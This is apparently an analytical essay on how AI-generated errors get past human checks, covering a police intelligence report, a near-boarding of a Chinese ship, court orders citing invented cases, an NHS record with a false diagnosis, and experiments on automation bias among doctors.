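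Confirmation bias makes a chatbot's mistakes more dangerous, because an officer who expects to read about violent fans has little reason to doubt an answer that describes them. The bias can also affect how the officer words the question, and "What did Maccabi fans do in Amsterdam?" can lead to a different answer from "What happened in Amsterdam?" Neither Cooke nor the committee gives the wording of the Copilot query, so we can't tell whether bias affected it.

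Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, was one of the last people who could have caught the errors before they reached Parliament. He reviewed the force's information about Amsterdam and raised no concerns about the evidence when he wrote to the Home Affairs Committee on 20 November. On 1 December he told the MPs that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, though he was still making inquiries. He relied on that assurance even though he had the Dutch inspectorate's report, which contradicted the intelligence and which he quoted at length in the same session.

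### The newspaper, the denials and the admission

*The Sunday Times* obtained a copy of the police report and asked the Dutch police about it. On 23 November it reported that they did not recognise some of the claims. The match had been played more than two weeks earlier, without Maccabi's fans in attendance.

An officer told Cooke that the force had drawn its key media messages from the silver commander's report. In a letter to the MPs on 21 November, an assistant chief constable repeated the claim that 500 to 600 fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities.

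The force then gave two wrong explanations for the West Ham match. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the Home Affairs Committee that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January he said that his force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. The committee found that other people in the force already knew about Copilot but had not told him. He corrected the record in a letter on 12 January, 80 days after the advisory group considered the report. He said he had honestly believed the advice he received.

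The committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He had trusted his officers' account of the error much as the advisory group had trusted their report. Even if an officer had found the non-existent match through a Google search, somebody should still have checked it, and the force could have started by asking why nobody had.

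Guildford has since retired. On 19 January 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced an investigation into the officers' conduct.

### A Chinese ship in the Middle East

The evidence for the American case is much weaker. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

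Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises how CNN's sources explained the error. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out.

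The military prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that the chatbot had contributed to it and realised that the report was wrong about what the ship was carrying. They called off the operation.

CNN relied on four unnamed sources. In Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, all four describe a move towards an operation, but only two say that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two others say that aircraft were already in the air. According to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*, neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's request for comment. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since they might refuse to discuss an operation against a Chinese ship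 whether or not the story was true.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Yet a source called the report "entirely false". The source may know the real cargo and have kept it from the reporters, or may mean only that the evidence didn't support the conclusion, in which case the cargo could still be unknown.

The claim that the report "almost started a war" is also one person's judgement, and it depends on how China would have reacted to a boarding that never took place. Even without that claim, the sources describe a serious mistake.

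### Many articles from one source

Within days, news outlets in several countries had carried the story. Their articles all rely on CNN, so ten of them are no stronger evidence than one, and the same is true of dependent sign-offs.

Some details also changed as news outlets retold the story. The "components" of a weapons programme became "nuclear arms on board" in the headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. In Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the planned boarding became an attack. The Times of Israel said the ship was heading for Iran, but CNN did not specify a destination, according to an account by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

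Most of these changes matter little, but one affects the explanation of the error. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst chose the secret and public information and fed it to the chatbot. In most other versions, the chatbot gathered the material. An analyst who chose the evidence had at least seen it and could have noticed that it didn't support the answer, but one who let the chatbot find it may never have looked at the intercepts. The majority version is probably closer to what CNN wrote.

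### What an official format adds

When the analyst used AI the second time, it changed how the claim looked but added no evidence about the ship. An officer who saw the claim in a chat window might have asked how the chatbot knew. Instead, commanders received a report "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and they treated it as accurate.

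Their trust was understandable, because a report in the standard format used to be a sign that somebody had done some work. In a hypothetical example, an analyst has 100 suspicions in a year, 20 of them wrong. She spends an afternoon with the sources writing up each one by hand, and in the process she finds that 15 of the wrong ones don't hold up and drops them. Her commanders receive 85 reports, of which five, or about 6%, are wrong. Then she gets software that can write up a suspicion in a minute, and the commanders receive all 100 reports, including the 20 that are wrong. The error rate has more than tripled, but each report looks the same as before, so the commanders have no reason to trust it less.

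The format of an official report can also hide which statements are facts and which are guesses. The West Ham match did not exist, so a reviewer could have caught the error by looking for the match. The chatbot in the American case seems to have drawn a false conclusion from real material. A reviewer who confirmed that the manifest and the intercepts existed might have approved the report as well sourced. To catch the error, she would have had to check whether they showed what the cargo was, and she would have had little reason to do so if the report stated the conclusion as a finding.

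We can't tell from either case how much difference the format made, because nobody gave the same claim to other readers without it. The Birmingham case is partial evidence against the format having mattered, since the advisory group accepted the ban on 16 October after spoken briefings and a letter, a week before the full written report existed. The number and seniority of the police officers at the meetings, which Cooke remarks on, may have mattered more there.

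An official document can also make an error easier to expose. *The Sunday Times* could ask in Amsterdam about the claims in the police report. Nobody can check the video call that way because it wasn't recorded, and Cooke still doesn't know what the two sides said, despite his powers as an inspector.

### Pressure to produce reports faster

One of CNN's sources said that hallucinations like the one about the ship had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the story, adds that some long-serving officials blame AI for pressure on analysts to write and circulate intelligence more quickly. Several sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. These are impressions from unnamed people, and they don't show how often such errors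 occur or whether younger analysts make more of them.

In January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make AI tools available to about three million military and civilian staff. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million had used the department's own platform, GenAI.mil, within five months. If CNN's sources are right, rules for checking the output have not kept pace. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays their account that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common standard for verifying what the tools produce.

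Supporters of the strategy may be right that faster analysis helps commanders make faster decisions and that the United States must not fall behind China, but drafting reports faster doesn't require approving them faster. If AI saves an analyst an afternoon of writing, she could spend part of it reading the intercepts. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, sees the danger in speed that comes at the expense of verification, according to his interview in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

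### Why one error stopped in time

In Birmingham, the advisory group met twice more in the three weeks between the first decision and the match, on 24 October and 3 November. It could have reversed its advice at either meeting but did not. Public criticism prompted it to reconsider, but it reviewed a new police report instead of the Dutch evidence. The errors came out only when journalists asked people who had been in Amsterdam.

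In the American case, officials inside the military found the error before anyone boarded the ship. Newspapers could not have found it, because the report and much of its evidence were secret. The public learned of the incident only months later.

The accounts of CNN's story don't explain why the officials looked again. Perhaps the military always re-examines its intelligence before an armed boarding. If so, the last check worked, and the main fault is that nobody made it before the aircraft took off. Or perhaps one person felt uneasy and asked a question that nobody was required to ask. TechRadar notes that it is also unclear which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. Without that information, we can't tell from the ship's escape whether the military has a dependable safeguard or was lucky.

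## Court orders that cited cases which do not exist

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and software that writes legal text sometimes invents these decisions. The opposing lawyer has a strong motive to expose an invented decision, but nobody in the Birmingham meetings had such a motive. Most of the inventions discovered are in documents filed by lawyers or by people representing themselves. However, at least three American judges have issued orders that contained invented material.

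### Two invented cases in a Georgia divorce

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in Georgia in April 2022. He notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, "by publication", meaning through a public notice instead of papers delivered to her, and the court granted the divorce in July. In October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case. She said that she had moved to Texas after they separated and that he had not tried hard enough to find her.

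Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, answered with a document that cited seven earlier cases, none of which appears to exist. The trial court refused Shahid's request in an order that cited two of those cases. Judge Watkins (2025) of the Georgia Court of Appeals observed in *Shahid v. Esaam* that the order "purports to have been prepared by" Lynch. American judges often ask one side's lawyer to draft an order, and sign it if they agree with it. This saves time, but it also turns one side's argument into the court's own words. The trial judge could have exposed the problem by looking up either case.

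Shahid appealed and pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. Lynch's brief did not respond to this, and of the 15 cases it cited, seven did not exist and four were real but irrelevant to the points she cited them for. She used one of the invented cases to support her request for legal fees, under a statute that Georgia courts have for more than thirty years refused to apply to appeals.

Some of the invented cases would have passed a quick search that only checked whether the name existed. The volume and page number that the brief gave for "Miller v. Miller" led to a real criminal decision about someone called Miller. Lynch's earlier filing cited a non-existent "Reynolds v. Reynolds", which shares its name with a real Georgia case that Shahid relied on.

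Lynch also argued that the appeal court could not review the trial court's findings of fact, because nobody had supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. They rely on the judge's order much as the library board relied on the manager's signature. Shahid overcame the presumption because the mistake was visible in the order itself. If the order had misreported what a witness said, she might have been unable to prove it.

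On 30 June 2025 the appeal court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500 on Lynch. Almost three years after her divorce, Shahid still had no valid ruling on whether her husband had looked for her properly.

The court suspected AI but did not establish that anyone had used it. Watkins wrote that the irregularities "suggest" generative AI, and later that the court could "only speculate" about the appeal brief. The court did not determine "who (or what)" had put the fictitious cases into the trial court's order. An appeal court in Georgia corrects errors of law and does not hear new evidence, so the court could not investigate how Lynch worked.

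One part of the appeal court's reasoning is weak. The court noted that 73% of the citations in the brief were bogus and called this consistent with a general-purpose language model, because Stanford researchers had found such models wrong at least 75% of the time about a court's core ruling. But the researchers measured wrong answers to questions, using models as old as ChatGPT 3.5, and there is no reason to expect the share of bogus citations in a brief to match that figure. A stronger reason to suspect AI is that a lawyer has little to gain from deliberately inventing cases that her opponent can look up. The court didn't need to decide whether AI had invented the cases, since the order was defective either way.

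### Two federal orders drafted with AI

In the summer of 2025, two federal court orders included invented material that came from the judges' own offices. Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges what had happened. Neals (2025) in New Jersey and Wingate (2025) in Mississippi explained in letters that October.

| | Judge Neals | Judge Wingate |
|---|---|---|
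| Subject of the case | A securities lawsuit involving the company CorMedix | A Mississippi law that bans diversity programmes in public schools |
| Who used AI | A law school intern, who used ChatGPT for legal research | A law clerk, who used Perplexity to help draft the order from public court documents |
| Review that the draft skipped | Several levels of review, including a check of the citations | The same |
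| Who noticed | The defendants' lawyers, in a letter of 22 July | The defendants, in a motion that the other side did not oppose |
| When the order came out | 30 June | 20 July, replaced on 23 July |
| What the judge changed | Put his spoken ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened the review | Added a review by a second law clerk and required staff to print every cited case and attach it |

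Neither order is known to have cited a wholly invented case. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, a speech by Grassley, Neals's order contained fake quotations, some of them attributed to the defendants, and misstated earlier decisions. Wingate's order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law and referred to sworn statements by people who did not appear in the case. According to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025), this order paused enforcement of the state's ban, so the errors were in a document with immediate legal force.

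Both judges say somebody posted an early draft by mistake. If so, their reviews might have caught the errors, but nothing prevented a draft from being posted without review. In their letters, the judges don't explain how this happened or whether either of them had read the draft. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges signed the final rulings, which would make the judge the last person to approve each one.

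The intern in New Jersey broke both the judge's rule and the law school's by using AI, and told nobody. In the West Midlands, too, AI was used despite a ban, and the people who received the work had no warning.

Wingate's printing rule would have stopped the Georgia order, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. It would have done little to catch the wrong parties and missing statements in his own order, because the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the case file to find them, and the printing rule doesn't require that.

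In August, Wingate called the mistakes "clerical". He later explained that he meant a failure to confirm certain information, not errors in the core legal reasoning. The word still seems too mild, because the order referred to evidence that nobody had given.

Both judges removed the faulty orders from public view, explaining in their letters that other people, including litigants without a lawyer, might otherwise cite them. Grassley still called the lack of transparency "breathtaking" in his later speech. The danger the judges described is real, because a lawyer who searches for an invented case may find a genuine court order that cites it, which seems to confirm that the case exists. Haber names "brief banks", the collections of old filings that lawyers reuse, as another route by which invented precedents spread. But removing an order also makes it harder for the public to learn what went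 wrong. The courts could have left both orders up with "withdrawn" across every page and a list of the errors.

### Why a second signature does not excuse the first

In December 2025 Carlton Reeves, another federal judge in Mississippi, dealt with invented evidence in a lawsuit that a Dr Pauliah had brought against the University of Mississippi Medical Center. The center had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. To show that they were in dispute, Pauliah signed a declaration, a written statement that a court can treat as evidence. It was more than 40 single-spaced pages long and quoted depositions, the sworn interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial.

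The quotations came with page and line numbers. According to Exterro's *Hallucinating the Facts*, the medical center's lawyers checked the transcripts and found that the quotations did not exist. Pauliah's lawyer was even better placed to notice, since he had conducted the depositions and had copies of the transcripts, but he used some of the false quotations to argue that the case should go to trial.

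At a hearing, each man largely blamed the other. The lawyer said they had each drafted about half. Pauliah said he had written two or three paragraphs, a claim Reeves called "preposterous". Pauliah eventually admitted that he had used generative AI for at least part of the declaration and had not reviewed it before signing.

eDiscovery Today's *Multiple Fabricated Quotations from the Depositions in the Case* (2026) quotes the passage in which Reeves held that "neither is blameless". The lawyer had acknowledged a duty to review whatever his client prepared, but Pauliah had himself signed a declaration he hadn't reviewed. A court gives a declaration weight because it is the signer's own evidence and the signer vouches for it. A lawyer's review can add a check but can't replace that vouching. If each man's signature had excused the other, neither would have needed to read the document. Reeves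 ordered the lawyer to pay the other side's lawyers $4,000 and take a course on AI hallucinations, and ordered Pauliah to pay them $1,000.

Under Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing that law. In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi applied the rule in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* to four lawyers, two on each side of a dispute over legal fees. On each side, a lawyer from another state had used AI to prepare filings that cited non-existent cases, and a Mississippi lawyer had co-signed them without checking the citations or knowing about the AI use.

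One of the co-signers had let his colleague sign his name to earlier filings that he hadn't read. He didn't know about the new filings, but he accepted that he had given her reason to think she could sign for him again. The court found that he and the other co-signer had been negligent, removed both from the case and fined them $1,000 each. It found that the two drafters had acted in bad faith, barred them from appearing in new cases there for two years and fined them $2,500 and $3,500. The court also warned local lawyers against "serving as a rubberstamp".

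People do not always check AI output, even when they have a duty to. One drafter, a partner, ignored her firm's written policy requiring lawyers to verify the software's output. The other apologised at a hearing in January 2026 and then filed more invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case in March. The Mississippi court had not yet fined her, so this is little evidence of whether fines work, but the embarrassment of the hearing evidently did not deter her.

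### When an opponent catches the error

An opposing lawyer is in many ways an ideal reviewer. She can look up the same cases, knows how to read them, and benefits if they turn out to be false. Her job is also to disagree, which colleagues in a chain of sign-offs may find awkward. In the Georgia case, the two federal orders and the Pauliah case, the other side found the problem.

In three of those four cases, though, the court had already issued the order. The parties can't see an error introduced by a judge's staff until the court publishes the order. When one side drafts the order, the losing side may have to appeal to get a mistake corrected, and Shahid needed the appeal court's permission to appeal.

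Opposing lawyers also miss errors that should be easy to find. In the California case *Noland v. Land of the Free*, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated, according to WisBlawg (2025), a law library's blog. Anyone who checked two of the 23 at random had a 99.6% chance of finding at least one fabrication. The opposing lawyers did not notice, and the court found the fabrications itself. According to the ABA Journal, the court fined the lawyer responsible $10,000 but refused to award legal fees to his opponents because they had not detected the errors. Refusing the fees gives lawyers a financial reason to check each other's citations.

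A spot check is less likely to catch a fake citation when most of the citations are real. In the Withers case, the court found six invented cases spread over three filings. None of the four lawyers had noticed a fake on either side until the court told them. One of the drafters argued that her invented cases at least supported correct statements of law. The court gave her no credit for what it called, quoting another court, a "stroke of pure luck". If she was right about the law, that may explain why the other side said nothing. A lawyer who accepts a statement has little reason to look up the case cited for it, so opponents tend to miss false citations for claims that nobody disputes.

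An opponent who isn't there can't check anything, and Shahid says she didn't get proper notice of the divorce in 2022. An opponent without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case or be able to afford the databases lawyers use. Grassley pointed out that the parties in both federal cases had the money and skilled lawyers to push back, and he feared the truth might never have emerged if they had been poor or unrepresented.

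In those situations, the judge may be the only person who could check the citations. A judge who assumes that the other side would have objected to a false citation is treating the lack of an objection as confirmation that the citation is real.

### What the database of known cases can measure

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It had 149 entries in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Haber counted 979 on 1 March 2026. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. The database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by more than five a day from March to October 2026.

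Charlotin generally counts a case only if a court has found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated content. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, which he calls a judgment call. His total covers more than punished lawyers. Among the American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers, and only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction.

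American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Part of that rise could come from courts looking harder. eDiscovery Today doubts this, because better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. But few people reread the filings in a closed case, and a fake that nobody noticed in 2023 left no court decision for Charlotin to find. The rise is so steep that much of it is probably real, but the database can't show how much.

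The records also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. They can't be used to rank the tools either. The tool is listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified" for 466 of the 587 American lawyers, and ChatGPT may be the most common in the remaining entries only because so many people use it. Products made for lawyers also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering. Newer versions may do better.

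The database is even less useful for estimating how often invented cases reach a judge's order. Only about 20 American entries list neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant, and those cover expert witnesses and prosecutors as well as judges. An order like the one in Georgia could easily appear under the lawyer who drafted it.

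## A false diagnosis in a patient's record, and doctors given wrong advice

In court, the other side has a reason to look for an invented case, but no opposing side routinely checks a medical record. Its readers are mostly colleagues of the people who wrote it, and the patient, who could spot many of the errors, seldom reads it.

### A diabetic screening letter for a man without diabetes

Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London. A letter invited him to a diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. Nobody had ever told him he had diabetes, and after worrying briefly he assumed the letter was a clerical error. The next day he went for a blood test he had booked earlier. The nurse asked about the diagnosis, he said he wasn't diabetic, and they looked through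 his notes together.

The diagnosis came from a summary marked as "generated by Annie AI". Annie, a program made by Anima Health, processes a GP practice's incoming documents, such as hospital letters, and suggests a summary and medical codes to a member of staff. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about that time, but the summary didn't mention tonsillitis. It listed chest pain and shortness of breath, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", type 2 diabetes diagnosed late the year before, and several medicines with their doses. He said none of this was true, and other medical records that Nolan reviewed supported him. The summary also gave the address of the original document as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City".

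Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, said that a human reviewer at the practice, a medical summariser, spotted the mistake and started correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The reviewer was not rubber-stamping, and an experiment on reviewers would probably have counted the error as caught, even though it went into the record.

Noble called this a "one-off case of human error" and said that a person must review every document before the practice files it. That rule did not prevent the error, because the practice's software evidently let someone file the uncorrected draft after the review. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if the software writes completely inaccurate summaries. Both accounts can be true, since a person saved the wrong version, but this would have done little harm if the draft had been nearly correct. It is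 harder to know whether the case was a one-off, because the error came to light only when the man had a blood test the next day and a nurse asked about the diagnosis.

Anima did not answer Nolan's questions, so nobody has explained where the false details came from. Annie may have invented them. But "456 Care Road, Health City" looks like an address from a sample document, so Annie may instead have accurately summarised a test letter that ended up in the wrong place. In that case, a language model less prone to inventing details would not have prevented the error.

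The last step is also unconfirmed, though Nolan presumes that the summary led to the invitation, which fits the facts. The most likely route is through a medical code. Anima advertises on its website that Annie automatically attaches codes from SNOMED, a standard vocabulary of medical terms, to patients' cases, although Noble says that at this practice the software only suggests them. If a code for diabetes entered the man's record, a computer could have put him on the invitation list without anybody reading the summary. The code would not have included the absurd address, which was the clearest sign that something was wrong.

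Annie was registered as a Class I medical device, the low-risk category that includes bandages and examination lights. Nolan writes that a clinician must review the output of such tools before it enters a record, but she doesn't say whether the summariser was a clinician. Software that people rely on for decisions about care may belong in Class IIa, which has stricter controls, and Anima was applying for that category at the time.

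### Diagnostic momentum

Doctors call it diagnostic momentum when a provisional diagnosis comes to be treated as certain as it passes from one clinician to the next. In an invented case, an emergency doctor writes "chest pain, possibly angina". The discharge letter shortens this to "angina". The GP practice files it under "coronary artery disease", and a year later a surgeon reads that the patient has "known heart disease" and postpones an operation, although nobody has done a new test. Each reader had some reason to trust the note, because its writer had seen the patient more recently or knew more about hearts.

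Certainty grows here as it did in the library example, where a doubtful figure became "the established decline". In medicine, treatment can speed this up, because once somebody prescribes heart medicine as a precaution, the prescription starts to look like evidence of heart disease.

The London summary already contained that kind of support. A doctor who wondered whether such a young man really had type 2 diabetes would have found a date of diagnosis and a list of medicines and doses. The diagnosis, the date and the medicines all came from the same false entry, but they would have looked like three facts that agreed.

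The nurse could stop the error because the patient was sitting in front of her and could answer a question, which gave her better evidence than the record. He was also young and healthy, which may have made diabetes seem odd. If he had been 70 and overweight, she might have had no reason to ask, and he might have assumed that a doctor had found something and forgotten to tell him. The NHS employee similarly told Nolan that elderly and less literate patients may not know that anything is wrong. If so, plausible false diagnoses will tend to stay in records longest.

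### Errors in notes written by AI scribes

Annie summarises documents, whereas an AI scribe listens to a consultation and writes the note for the record, and often the letter to the patient too. Twenty-seven scribes are in use across the health service in England, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. The article describes a warning from Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients. In one case, a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another with a similar name. In another, a summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medicine.

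Patients were often the ones who noticed the errors. A patient is a good independent check because he was in the room and remembers the conversation without having read the note first. But he can only check what he gets to see, and he may not know how to spell the drug. The missing migraine instruction is harder to spot than the wrong drug because nothing on the page looks odd. Only a patient who remembers the instruction would notice the gap, and he doesn't much need the letter.

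Like the database of court cases, Healthwatch's collection can't show how often such errors happen. A proper estimate needs error counts for both the scribe's drafts and the signed notes, which researchers could get by comparing each with a recording of the consultation. The errors left in the signed notes matter more to patients, and their number probably depends on when the clinician signs. A doctor who reads the note before the next patient comes in can check it against a fresh memory. If she signs thirty notes at the end of the day, she can do little more than check whether each one sounds like a normal consultation, which a fluent note will do even if it's false.

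Some scribes may also be in use without the knowledge of the people meant to supervise them. In June 2025, NHS England warned GPs and hospitals that unapproved software could put patients at risk. Wes Streeting, then health minister, said he had heard "genuinely down the pub" that some clinicians were using scribes before their organisations had caught up. His account is anecdotal, but as in Birmingham, a colleague reading a note from one of these scribes would have no way of knowing that software had written it.

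### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

Cases like these don't show how a wrong suggestion changes a doctor's judgment, because nobody knows what the doctor would have decided without it. Experiments that deliberately give doctors wrong suggestions can better measure this effect.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They also saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, and 45.5% when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists did even worse when the suggestion was wrong.

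That gap is very large, but bad suggestions did not cause all of it. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared these results with readings done without AI. If the experienced readers would have scored 75% on their own, good suggestions raised their score by 7 points and bad ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have scored 65%, bad suggestions lowered it by about 20. A wrong rating also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, since a reader can be one step off on the scale.

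Another experiment tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms to learn why they make mistakes, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This looks like the weak form of automation bias. Asking a radiologist to justify her disagreements with the software won't help if she never looks at the tumour, because she'll see no reason to disagree.

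Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries that can burst, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group's 30 readings probably came from three people reading ten scans each, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune, and the mammography experts clearly weren't.

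### Doctors given wrong advice by a chatbot

A radiologist who gets a wrong suggestion can look at the image again, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis also gets an argument for it, which the doctor may find persuasive. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

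Three assessors, who didn't know which group a doctor was in, scored the answers. Doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with planted errors.

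These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because both groups got good advice on the other three cases. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the groups' scores on those cases differed by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest lost nothing, those who consulted it lost closer to 40 points. This is a rough estimate, but it is in the same range as the effect in the mammography study.

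The trial shows that 20 hours of training still left plenty of room for error. It doesn't show whether the training helped, since every participant had taken it, or whether doctors would have done better without a chatbot, since nobody worked without one. Half of the recommendations given to the altered group were wrong, far more than a hospital would knowingly tolerate, and it is hard to say which way this error rate biases the result. Frequent errors may have made the doctors suspicious, in which case rare ones would fool them more often. The cases were also on paper, so the doctors couldn't ask the patient, as the London nurse did.

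A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested 72 doctors who had AI training, using the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings by three other kinds of language model. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (range 1.4 to 13.9).

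The result is encouraging, but testing with planted errors may make the traffic light look more reliable than it is. A researcher had inserted the errors, so the three other models had no particular reason to share them. When a chatbot makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the light could then be green.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and diagnosis, found only one randomised trial that compared doctors' open-ended diagnostic reasoning with and without a chatbot. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

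### Wrong answers with a convincing source

One remedy is to show the doctor where an answer came from. In the library example, a page number beside the 31% might have been enough. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers and then cites them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

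The physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

The sources mattered both when CORA was right and when it was wrong. In 171 decisions, the physician started out wrong and CORA was right. Physicians switched to the right answer 77% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time when they thought none did. In another 48 decisions, the physician started out right and CORA was wrong.

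| CORA was wrong and the physician had been right | Decisions | Physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought no source supported CORA | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| Physician thought at least one source did | 23 | 8 (35%) |

So when a wrong answer seemed to have a source behind it, physicians gave up a correct answer about two times in three. These doctors had looked at the sources rather than approving the answer unchecked, but they were misled by the sources or misread them. A genuine textbook passage can describe a disease accurately without showing that a particular patient has it. The intelligence report about the Chinese ship apparently had the same weakness, a false conclusion based on real material.

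The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which wrong answers had convincing sources. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been quicker to judge that a source supported CORA. If so, their existing doubt, rather than the source, would explain why they accepted its wrong answer. A randomised test could settle this by giving physicians the same wrong answer, with a relevant-looking source for some and no source for others. The study also required physicians to give their own answer and then rate every source, which is more checking than they would probably do in a busy clinic.

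### What happened when Sweden used AI in breast screening

The best evidence in favour of AI assistance comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial with real patients. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening in 2021 and 2022. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

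Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, according to Sánchez. It also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. But a programme can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the main question was how many women would be diagnosed with what doctors call interval cancers, those found in the two years after a clear result and before the next screening.

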